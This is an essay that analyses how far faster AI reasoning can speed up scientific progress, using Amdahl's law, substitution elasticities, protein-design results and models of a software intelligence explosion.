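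Kelly objected in *Thinkism* that someone has to test every simulation against the real thing, at the real thing's pace. *Think Twice* concedes that physical tests are necessary. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a later essay on The Technium, Kelly added that a simulation can run faster than its subject only by leaving something out. He claimed that a simulation of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body.

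That is probably true of bodies, but leaving out details does no harm if they don't affect the answer. A laptop can calculate in seconds where the planets will be in a century, partly because it can treat each planet as a single point. Astronomers know this is safe because they have compared such calculations with the sky for centuries. Nobody yet knows which details of an ageing cell are safe to ignore, and finding out is a large part of the problem Kelly described.

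In terms of Bayes' rule, a simulation helps calculate P(D | A), the probability that a theory gives to some data, but it can't supply the data. A simulation of Mercury based on Newton's laws would miss the extra hundredth of a degree per century in the rotation of its orbit, however finely it divided the orbit. A simulated collider would never produce a particle that was missing from its equations. A simulation can therefore replace an experiment only if the result follows from a theory that already holds under similar conditions. Heninger notes that every theory has passed its tests only within a certain range, and the experiments scientists most want to do are often outside that range.

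It can also be hard to tell whether a wrong forecast came from the model or from the measurements. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted both the GraphCast model and its starting conditions. Changing either one alone improved the forecasts by a similar amount, so they could not tell from the improvement where the error had come from. They then accepted changes to the starting conditions only if the changes also improved the forecasts of a second model, Pangu-Weather. The gap between the two models' average reductions in error narrowed from 64% to 10%, which suggests that the remaining changes were closer to real corrections of the measurements. The second model helped because it made different mistakes, but the researchers still needed a record of the actual weather to score both models.

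### A proof without observations

Mathematicians can settle questions without observing anything, because a proof depends only on axioms and definitions. For example, on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI.

More data could not have proved the hypothesis. Computers had already checked trillions of cases, and all of them agreed with it, but infinitely many remained. A proof needed an argument that covered every case. Anthropic reports that an earlier attempt by Claude led to new results but did not resolve the hypothesis. A later attempt could succeed without anyone having to build an instrument or wait for an experiment.

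Checking the proof was also a matter of computation. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent programs had accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports four further checks that found no errors, including one in which a separately written program examined almost 1.5 million declarations.

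Problems like this have a w close to zero in the formula T = nτ + w, apart from any time the AI spends waiting for its human partners. Faster hardware can therefore speed up almost the whole job, as long as the AI can find the proof at all.

Physicists use the same kind of mathematics but have to check it against the world. Bernhard Riemann, who proposed the hypothesis, also worked out the geometry of curved spaces in the 1850s, about sixty years before Einstein used it in general relativity. His geometry would be equally valid if the universe were flat. Astronomers had to photograph the stars during an eclipse to find out whether the Sun curves the space around it.

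## How far faster reasoning speeds up science

Scientists choose an experiment, wait for the result, work out what it means and choose the next one. Faster hardware shortens the time spent thinking. How much sooner a discovery comes depends on how long the results take, and on whether better thinking can shorten that wait too.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei applies the economic concept of marginal returns to intelligence. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots helps little, so the marginal return to pilots is low. Amodei proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, by considering how much being smarter would help with a particular task, and how soon.

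The AI he imagines is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works 10 to 100 times faster than a person, and runs as millions of copies that can direct people and laboratory equipment. He doubts it would transform the world within days, because building hardware and running biological experiments take time. He also doubts it would achieve little, since he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would solve much faster. He lists five factors that would limit the AI.

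| Limiting factor | Amodei's example |
|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to follow one another |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too little collider data to choose between them |
| Intrinsic complexity | Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead |
| Constraints from humans | Clinical trials have legal requirements, and people are slow to change their habits |
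| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light |

In the formula T = nτ + w, delays in the outside world are part of w, so a faster chip doesn't shorten them. Kelly's argument against thinkism also relies on slow experiments and missing data, but Amodei expects most of these limits to weaken over time and treats only physical laws as absolute. A clever enough AI might learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, help to build a bigger collider, or make clinical trials simpler.

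### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei expects powerful AI to speed up biology at least tenfold, so that 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10. The AI would do nearly everything a biologist does, including planning experiments and telling people or robots how to run them. His main argument is that over half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as a new kind of microscope or the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks lack of ingenuity holds back these discoveries more than lack of laboratory time does.

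His evidence is that the same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, that many began as small projects nobody expected much from, and that they could often have come years earlier. His example is CRISPR. He says biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind it, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. The example is weakened by the fact that for most of that time nobody knew CRISPR was an immune system. Biologists confirmed it only in 2007, with experiments on bacteria and viruses, and the gene-editing method followed five years later. Successful laboratories also attract money and talented students, which may be partly why the same people keep making discoveries.

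Amodei thinks that most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once. But some do, and experiments take time, so he is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year. He is nevertheless open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10. This sounds inconsistent, because 1,000 years in ten is the same average rate as 100 in one. It makes sense if there is a fixed delay at the start:

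t = L + P/r

Here t is the time the AI needs, L is the fixed delay, P is the amount of progress, measured in years of ordinary research, and r is how many of those years the AI completes per calendar year after the delay. If L were four years and r were 200, a century of progress would take four and a half years and a millennium would take nine. These numbers are illustrative. Amodei gives no figure for L, although it largely determines whether his forecast is right.

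Critics objected that the essay underrates systems far beyond human level. Its scenario seems to keep AI a bit smarter than the best people, and perhaps 100 times faster, for the whole 5 to 10 years. The critics saw no reason why progress would stop there. AI could put far more thought into each bottleneck than civilisation has ever put into any subject, so it is hard to be confident that there is no way round. If AI can invent new measuring tools for biology, it can presumably also build robots or molecular machines that run experiments faster.

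Amodei anticipated some of this in a footnote. He expects AI to keep improving itself, but with less effect than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence will increasingly determine the pace of progress. This is convincing for the first year or two, when scientists will still be using today's laboratories, but less so for the end of the decade, because he also says that AI will gradually find ways around those factors, and a much more intelligent AI would probably find them sooner. The critics have not shown how quickly anyone could build the new machines, which would themselves need testing.

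### Amdahl's law for whole fields

Duraisamy, who studies turbulence, puts numbers on this disagreement in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* by treating a whole field as one job and applying Amdahl's law. He divides what slows a field down into deep thinking, routine work, experiments and data, money and infrastructure, and verification and regulation. AI mainly speeds up the first two. He guesses that these make up perhaps 90% of the bottleneck in pure mathematics, but that AI could address only about 30% in commercial aviation, where companies also have to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours, convince regulators and replace fleets.

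Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* gives a more pessimistic example from biomedicine. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project's time, doing them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%.

| Field | Share that AI speeds up | Greatest possible speedup | If the share were five points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 90% | 10 times | 20 times |
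| Commercial aviation | 30% | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| Blekhman's biomedical project | 5% | 1.05 times | 1.1 times |

The last column shows how much the results depend on the guesses. An error of five points barely changes the result for aviation but doubles it for mathematics.

By the same law, Amodei's tenfold speedup would require AI to accelerate at least 90% of the work in biology, as large a share as Duraisamy allows for mathematics. Blekhman's 5% covers only reading and forming hypotheses, whereas Amodei also counts designing experiments and inventing new methods. But Blekhman lists many delays that AI barely affects. Mice take months to breed, ethics committees take months to approve studies, and a grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award.

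These calculations treat the shares as fixed, which is their weak point. Duraisamy admits that the shares could change once AI passes some threshold. They have already changed in the study of proteins. Kohli (2026) writes in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* that finding the shape of a single protein in the laboratory could take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, where Kohli leads scientific research, can predict a shape in seconds, and its database covers over 200 million proteins. Computation replaced a slow experiment, which increased the share of the work that AI could address.

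AlphaFold succeeded only because other people had already done the experiments. Duraisamy estimates that the data it learned from took about 100,000 PhD-years to produce. He says AI weather forecasts likewise depend on more than 50 years of work on simulations and on methods for combining measurements. Where no such record exists, somebody has to create one first.

In mathematics, the share of work that AI can't speed up is shrinking too. Referees spent about four years on Thomas Hales's 1998 proof about the densest way to stack spheres, and said they were 99% certain of it. The Lean community certified Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after its release in November 2026. If checking of this kind made up most of Duraisamy's remaining 10%, and computers cut that 10% to 1%, the limit on the speedup would rise from 10 times to 100.

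### Better experiments instead of more

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that fast minds will have to wait for results. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they compare research to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel by horse. A car that is ten times faster cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour. The whole trip now takes 72 minutes, so it is only 2.5 times faster.

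But they think the comparison exaggerates the problem, because a good reasoner can also shorten the hour in the shop. It might notice that existing data contain the answer, or think of a quicker test. It could replace one slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones run at the same time. If a quick test is right 80% of the time, the majority of nine such tests is right 98% of the time, provided their errors are independent. If all nine share a flaw, repeating the test doesn't help. The reasoner could also combine several tests in one experiment and put more thought into untangling the results.

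Their most ambitious suggestion is to order a single bacterium that carries the genes for every drug the AI wants to try, instead of ordering the drugs one by one. A designer can also sometimes skip the test by building something that works whichever theory is right. They give the example of the GPS satellites, which had one clock that allowed for Einstein's theory and one that didn't.

People already plan experiments around how much time and money they take. Programmers can test a change in seconds, so they try things constantly and fix what breaks. A space probe is so expensive that engineers spend years getting it right and pack in as many instruments as they can. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a mind that thinks thousands of times faster to treat most experiments as people treat space probes.

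They also cite the Human Genome Project, the effort to read all of a person's DNA, which finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget. Taking 13 years instead of 15 is only a 1.15-fold speedup. The better evidence is that researchers mapped most of the genome in the final two years, with improved methods and equipment, so they did overcome the bottleneck. But reaching that point took about eleven years, and a faster thinker would have saved only the part of those years spent thinking.

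### Twelve experiments

Suppose a project needs twelve experiments of one month each, and scientists spend half a month thinking before each round of experiments. The total time is

T = R(h + e)

where R is the number of rounds, h is the thinking time per round and e is the length of an experiment. Faster hardware reduces h. Better reasoning can also reduce R, by planning several experiments at once, and perhaps e, by finding quicker ones.

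| Plan | Rounds | Experiments | Thinking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 12 | 12 months | 6 months | 18 months |
| One at a time, instant thinking | 12 | 12 months | none | 12 months |
| Three at a time | 4 | 4 months | 2 months | 6 months |
| Three at a time, instant thinking | 4 | 4 months | none | 4 months |

Instant thinking alone makes the project 1.5 times faster, which is the limit under Amdahl's law if nothing else changes. Running three experiments at a time makes it three times faster even with slow thinking, and doing both makes it 4.5 times faster.

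Whether running experiments three at a time works as well as running them one at a time depends on the question. Twelve yes-or-no experiments can identify the right one of 4,096 explanations if each halves the remaining possibilities. If the scientists number the explanations in binary, and each experiment can reveal one digit, they could run all twelve in the same month. They can't do that if an experiment needs something that an earlier one produced, such as a new strain of mouse, or if they don't know what to ask until they have seen the last result. If they learn only as much from three experiments chosen together as from two chosen in turn, the project needs six rounds and takes at least six months.

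Parallel experiments also have to test different ideas, and current AI systems are not very good at producing them. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 leading models published studies and asked for new hypotheses that would extend them. By a standard measure of diversity, ten hypotheses in materials science amounted to about 2.9 distinct ones when they came from one model, and only 3.6 when they came from ten different models. In biology the figures were 2.6 and 3.1. If this held for Amodei's millions of copies, they would contribute far fewer ideas than their number suggests. However, the models all answered from the same paper, and copies with different data and notes might well differ more.

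### Evidence from protein laboratories

AI has progressed more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics because biology depends on laboratory work, as Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) notes, but results are starting to arrive. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made a procedure for copying DNA 79 times more efficient, with people running the experiments. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, working with another company's AI chemist, found an additive that raised a reaction's yield for over 80% of the starting materials tested. Improvements like these can help every later project that uses the method, much as Amodei expects of new tools. But the 79-fold gain in efficiency doesn't make research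 79 times faster, because the cells still need time to grow.

The best evidence on design comes from proteins made to bind to a chosen target, as many drugs do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, reports evidence of binding for all five human proteins targeted. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, specialised models chose the amino acids and filtered the candidates, and an outside laboratory tested 322 designs. Of these, 35 (10.9%) bound their targets. One target accounted for 18 of the 35 and another for only one.

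If every design has a 10.9% chance of success, 26 designs are enough for a 95% chance of at least one success. The hardest target would need about 190, because its success rate was about 1.6%, assuming it received a fifth of the designs. Success means only that the protein binds to its target. OpenAI published no data on how strongly the proteins bind, whether they have the desired effect, or whether they are toxic.

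Anthropic ran a similar test that left more of the work to the AI. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), two Claude models received the names of 16 targets, a long set of general instructions and a computing budget. The models chose which part of each target to aim at, ran open-source design software, and returned 30 ranked designs per target after 24 to 48 hours. Of the 1,320 designs with usable measurements, 354 (27%) bound to their targets. Anthropic was testing its own product, but two outside laboratories measured the designs without knowing which model had produced each one.

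Good ranking becomes more important as ideas become easier to generate. A commenter on Blekhman's post pointed out that if AI produces candidates faster than laboratories can test them, the ranking decides which ones get tested, and suggested checking the ranking by testing some low-ranked candidates as well. Anthropic's data allow a partial check because the laboratories tested all 30 designs. Of those that Claude ranked first, 49% bound, compared with an average of 27%.

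Shanehsazzadeh notes that early projects screened 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find a few that bound, while recent methods need tens or hundreds. *Latent-X* (2025), a paper on a specialised design model, reports success on every target with 30 to 100 designs each. Better reasoning has therefore greatly reduced the number of experiments, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. It has reduced the waiting much less, because laboratories test designs in parallel and can test 100,000 in a single round, as they can 30. Smaller batches mainly make the work cheaper and let more laboratories do it.

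Suppose designing the proteins takes two days and making and testing them takes two weeks, so a round lasts 16 days. Running Claude on infinitely fast hardware would shorten the round to 14 days, only a 1.14-fold speedup.

### Materials waiting for a test

In the search for new materials, the gap between proposing and testing is much wider. GNoME, another system from Google DeepMind, predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures and classified 380,000 of them as stable. Kohli describes this as equivalent to 800 years of scientific progress, but adds that laboratories still have to make and test the most promising structures. Other researchers had independently made 736 of the structures by the time GNoME's results came out, according to Bisht and colleagues. At ten a day, a laboratory would need 104 years to try all 380,000.

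The figure of 736 doesn't show that the other predictions are wrong, since hardly anyone had tried to make those materials. But Bisht and colleagues also cite a review that judged whether the proposed materials were new, possible to make, and useful. The overwhelming majority failed at least one of these tests, so the "800 years of progress" consists mostly of suggested materials.

Bisht and colleagues argue that a bottleneck for discovery in the natural sciences is physical verification, which is "slow, partial, and itself requires interpretation". A proof assistant accepts or rejects a proof within seconds, but calculating whether a material is stable takes hours and gives only an approximate answer, and trying to make the material can take months. Even then the result may be unclear. When researchers measure how well a new battery material conducts, for example, the reading combines the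 resistance of the material itself, the boundaries between its crystals and the electrical contacts, and an expert has to separate the three.

Interpretation is a form of thinking, so better reasoning could ease that part of the bottleneck, but today's systems often interpret evidence poorly. Bisht and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 25,000 runs by AI agents, in which the agents ignored evidence in 68% of cases and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. They conclude that current AI scientists can't make discoveries on their own, and that bigger models of the same kind won't fix this. They exempt mathematics and don't claim that a better design is impossible. These failures are little evidence about the much more capable AI that Amodei has in mind, but that AI would still have to wait months for the material.

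### Drug trials and faster laboratories

The longest waits are in medicine. Duraisamy says that an AI might design a promising drug in hours, but that testing it in animals and people will take years. Insilico Medicine, for example, used AI to design rentosertib, a treatment for a lung disease. The company took about 18 months to get from choosing a biological target to choosing the molecule, including the time spent making and testing dozens of alternatives. The first volunteers took the drug about nine months later, in late 2021. Results from a trial with 71 patients appeared in June 2025, and the drug still needed larger trials. If the design stage had taken no time, the whole process up to those results would have been about a quarter shorter.

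Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The statistics support him. By a common rule of thumb, each of the two groups in a trial needs about

16/d²

patients, where d is the drug's effect divided by the normal variation between patients. If d is 0.2, that is 400 patients per group. If d is 0.8, it is only 25. A better drug therefore needs a smaller trial, which can recruit its patients sooner, so better reasoning at the design stage can reduce the waiting later on.

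Amodei notes that mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 were approved in nine months and thinks two months would have been enough. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of seeing the virus's genome, so designing it faster would have saved almost no time. Regulators and trial organisers could have saved much more. A larger effect also doesn't speed up testing when the effect is slow to appear. Amodei admits that AI could double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years without anyone knowing by then that it had.

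Some laboratory work can become much faster. Blekhman reports that Capable, a startup in San Francisco, has built a laboratory that goes from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the laboratory's six parts involves designing drugs with AI. To save time, the company set up its own facility for mouse experiments, obtained approval for its procedures in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speedup came from reorganising the laboratory, not from the AI. A day is too short to find out whether a tumour comes back. The company was also still hiring engineers to automate more of the work.

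Faster laboratories make fast thinking more valuable. Suppose that Capable's laboratory could complete each of the twelve experiments in the earlier example in one day, running them one at a time with 15 days of thinking before each. The project would take 192 days instead of 18 months, and thinking would take up 94% of the time instead of a third. Instant thinking would then cut the project to 12 days, making it 16 times faster, compared with only 1.5 times faster in the original example.

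## AI research, where experiments run on computers

AI researchers test an idea by training a model with it and measuring the result, so their experiments run entirely on computers, without the lab animals or particle colliders that some other fields need. Forecasters treat AI research separately for this reason, and because it can feed back on itself. If AI systems do the research, a better algorithm gives the company better or cheaper researchers. Some forecasters think this feedback could keep accelerating progress without any new hardware, which they call a *software intelligence explosion*.

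The experiments still take time. The length of each one, e in the formula T = R(h + e), depends on how much computing it needs and how many chips the company can spare. The AI models doing the research use the same supply of chips, and running a model at its fastest uses chips inefficiently, so faster thinking can leave fewer chips for training runs.

Unlike a cell's metabolism, though, e can shrink as research succeeds. If a new algorithm trains an equally good model with half the computation, the company can run twice as many experiments at that level. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI progress might accelerate, applied similar reasoning to the time it takes to train a new model. If AI researchers made training 10,000 times more efficient, a three-month training run would deliver the whole gain, but a one-month run would still deliver a gain of about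 3,300 times. He thought that large experiments, which can take weeks or months, were a stronger objection to very fast progress than training time, though not a decisive one.

### How well thinking can replace computing

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of computing to researchers by σ%. The standard formula for combining the two inputs is

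F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here F is the company's effective research effort, K is the computing available for research, L is research labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight on computing, between 0 and 1. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of computing. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of computing puts a ceiling on F. At σ = 0, more of one is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes. At σ = 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which has no ceiling.

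Suppose the weights are equal, σ is 0.5, and the units make today's K and L both equal to 1. The exponent (σ−1)/σ is then −1, and with computing fixed the formula reduces to

F = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/L)

Doubling research labour raises output to 1.33 times its original level, ten times as much labour raises it to 1.82 times, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98 times. Unlimited labour would only double output. These figures follow Amdahl's law for a job in which half of the work speeds up in proportion to labour.

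The ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1. With equal weights it is 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

| Elasticity of substitution | Greatest speedup with computing fixed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

A small error in σ can therefore change the estimated speedup from modest to enormous. The weights also matter. When σ is 0.5, the speedup is capped at 1/γ, so reducing computing's weight, γ, from 0.5 to 0.1 would raise the cap from two times to ten.

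### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers during that decade. A company's response to the change in prices reveals how readily it can replace one input with the other, so they fitted the equation

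ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where w is a researcher's wage and r is the price of a unit of computing. The result was an elasticity of 2.58, which means that computing and labour replace each other easily and a shortage of computing sets no ceiling.

Their second model counts experiments instead of computing. A company about to train a very large AI model may learn little from tests on tiny ones, so this model counts only "near-frontier" experiments, those close in size to the company's largest training runs. The number of these experiments depends on the company's computing for research divided by the computing it uses to train its main AI models. With this change, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking adds nothing without extra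 experiments.

The two models give different values of σ because computing became cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Suppose the price of computing falls to a tenth, wages and staff numbers stay the same, and a company buys 100 times as much computing for research. Its ratio of computing to researchers has risen 100-fold in response to a tenfold change in relative prices, so σ is 2. Now suppose its largest model also needs 100 times as much computing to train. Each near-frontier experiment then costs ten times as much, and the company can run only as many as before. The number of experiments per researcher has stayed the same despite the tenfold rise in their price, so σ is 0.

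Neither estimate is solid. The first model treats computing of any size as the right input. If that were correct, adding the size of the main training runs to the equation should have left the estimate unchanged, but it fell from 2.58 to about zero, which counts against the model. The second model has worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio taken from a 2024 news report about OpenAI. A different but constant ratio would not affect the estimates, but if the ratio changed over time, both could be wrong. The second could be badly wrong, because the assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance.

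In Whitfill and Wu's model, when σ is below 1, a software intelligence explosion can happen only if new ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion.

### Davidson's case against the bottleneck

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) responds to researchers at Epoch AI, who had cited an estimated elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Davidson calculates that a similar elasticity in AI research would limit software progress to about six times its present speed, however many AI researchers a company ran or however fast they thought. He considers any limit below ten times implausible.

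One of his reasons is that factories are a poor guide. In the data behind such estimates, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies only about twofold, while AI could multiply research labour by thousands or more. The estimates also cover hiring more workers, but not workers becoming cleverer or thinking faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because businesses need time to reorganise around a new mix of inputs. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise in days or weeks, in which case thinking speed would matter partly because it raises σ.

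Davidson also thinks researchers waste a lot of computing. In his 2023 talk, he suggested using abundant AI labour to find bugs before a run starts, stop an experiment as soon as the answer is clear, and spend much longer analysing each result. Many improvements to how a finished model uses tools or instructions need no large experiment. Researchers could also run more tests at small scale, since OpenAI had predicted the performance of one of its GPT models from runs with a ten-thousandth of the computing.

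Sceptics reply that results from small tests may not hold for larger models. One commenter on the slow-corporations post described below asked whether researchers could have invented reasoning models or tool use by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, which were probably too weak to show any benefit. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example. A mixture-of-experts design might make training 1.1 times more efficient in a small run but four times more efficient in a run 100,000 times larger, so a company that tested it only in small runs might discard it. He accepts that such algorithms make a software intelligence explosion less likely, but thinks the effect is small if companies measure their progress every few months, as he guesses they do.

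He also answers the sceptics with evidence from the previous ten years. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. If those experiments were the bottleneck, he argues, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and it didn't. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck argument, in which experiments had been the scarce input all along. It is weaker evidence about the future. If companies were short of researchers at the time, they could have lost some experiments without slowing down, but a company with millions of AI researchers would be short of experiments instead.

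Davidson concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, which would mean that computing holds back an explosion only in its later stages. But the value of σ matters earlier than this suggests. With equal weights and 1,000 times as much research labour, the formula gives a speedup of about 10 times if σ is 0.83 and 32 times if it is 1. He estimates a 10 to 40% chance that, in under a year, better software alone could have the same effect as at least 100,000 times more training compute.

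A commenter on that post argued that the formula's limit on the speedup is too low. The commenter imagined a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than a real one. Someone in that world could assume equal weights, apply the manufacturing elasticity and conclude that billions of superintelligent colleagues would make Bob's work only a few times faster. Real companies are already far more than a few times faster than Bob. The low limit comes from assuming that labour and computing are in balance today, which the commenter thought would be an astonishing coincidence, given how much faster computing has grown than labour.

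### Slow corporations

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) ask how much an AI company would lose if its researchers had far less time. They use the answer, rather than a formula, to estimate what a company would gain from researchers with far more time. They imagine three companies that each use the same total computing, measured in years of work by one H100 chip.

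| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | All average for a leading AI company | Mixed, like today's companies | All among the world's best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

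AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers that think 50 times faster than people. Each would get 50 years of thinking in a calendar year, but the chips would do only a year's work. SlowCorp reverses the comparison, giving its staff one-fiftieth as much time as NormalCorp's staff to decide how to use the same amount of computing.

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need about a tenth of its year, at most, to match SlowCorp's achievements. They argue that if losing time and talent makes research at least ten times slower, a similar gain should make it roughly ten times faster or more. Their best guess for AutomatedCorp is a 20-fold speedup. Anyone who expects a much smaller gain has to explain why slowing researchers down would matter so much more than speeding them up.

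The production formula offers one explanation. With equal weights and σ at 0.5, cutting research labour to a fiftieth makes progress about 25 times slower, but multiplying it by 50 makes progress less than twice as fast. With σ at 1, the change is sevenfold in both directions. The thought experiment is therefore evidence for a large speedup only if computing power is not about to become the scarce input.

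Greenblatt and Lifland discuss this objection, using the example of a wheat farm with a sensible balance of land and water. The farm would suffer badly with 100 times less water, but would gain little from 100 times more. Companies might similarly have adjusted their spending until researchers and chips were in balance. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt this, because the computing used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, and because companies can't hire anyone who thinks 50 times faster. The second reason is strong, since a company that could choose the speed of its researchers might well have chosen a different mix.

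Critics in the comments thought the comparison made SlowCorp look worse than it should. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher, and one commenter pointed out that today's methods evolved around a very different ratio. If AI research had always worked under SlowCorp's conditions, companies would have automated much more of the routine testing and learned to finish large training runs in a day. SlowCorp would still be slower than NormalCorp, but probably by less, so the implied gain for AutomatedCorp would shrink too, though the commenter couldn't guess by how much.

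The thought experiment also distinguishes faster researchers from more researchers. Another commenter warned that 1,000 research teams might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. Under a harsh assumption about duplication, multiplying the number of researchers by N multiplies useful labour by only N^0.4, so having 50 times as many researchers is worth about as much as having the same number think five times faster. Making each researcher 50 times faster avoids that loss, because one mind can use each result before choosing the next experiment. But extra speed helps less if a researcher has already thought of the best available experiment and is waiting for its result.

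### Growth models from 2026

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 are about whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration. An example from Davidson's talk illustrates their shared logic. One AI researcher works for three months and writes three papers, which make AI efficient enough to run two such researchers on the same chips. If the next doubling takes four papers, the pair finish them in two months, and progress is accelerating. If it takes eight, they need four months, and progress is slowing down. Progress can keep accelerating even as ideas become harder to find, as long as each doubling takes less than twice the effort of the one before.

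Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, multiply the strengths of the links in this loop. They measure AI capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In their rough calibration, raising research effort by a small percentage eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by the same percentage, and each 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. The loop sustains itself if one extra point makes research at least 15% more productive, because a 15% gain eventually adds about one more point (15 × 0.065 ≈ 1).

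Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual effect on productivity is 9% per point. Anthropic's staff had reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, after a period in which its models gained 16 points, and 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4. On these figures, each point leads to less than 0.6 of another, so the loop is not yet self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but that the effect per point has been rising.

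Their model treats computing for experiments and computing that runs AI researchers as separate inputs. They can apply the 15% test without knowing σ because they look only at current gains in research productivity. If experiments later become scarce, the effect of each extra point will fall, and an acceleration already under way could stop. The paper, whose authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls the pair's earlier findings on σ inconclusive. It also cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. That is far from the ratio of one to three that Whitfill and Wu had assumed, although the two figures may define research computing differently.

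Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides progress into two parts. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work a unit of computing produces on the tasks that AI can already do. An intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If capability improves too slowly, the tasks left to people slow progress, and if efficiency does, the fixed stock of chips can't supply enough AI labour for the growing number of tasks AI can do.

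He estimates the return to each, meaning the number of times it doubles when research effort doubles. He measures capability as the most research that people and AI could do together if AI labour were unlimited. An explosion requires both returns to exceed 1. For efficiency, he divides a growth rate of 0.92 a year by one of 0.86 for research staff, which gives 1.07, barely enough. For capability he gets 3.45, mostly because METR's time horizon has been doubling every 131 days. When he varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion.

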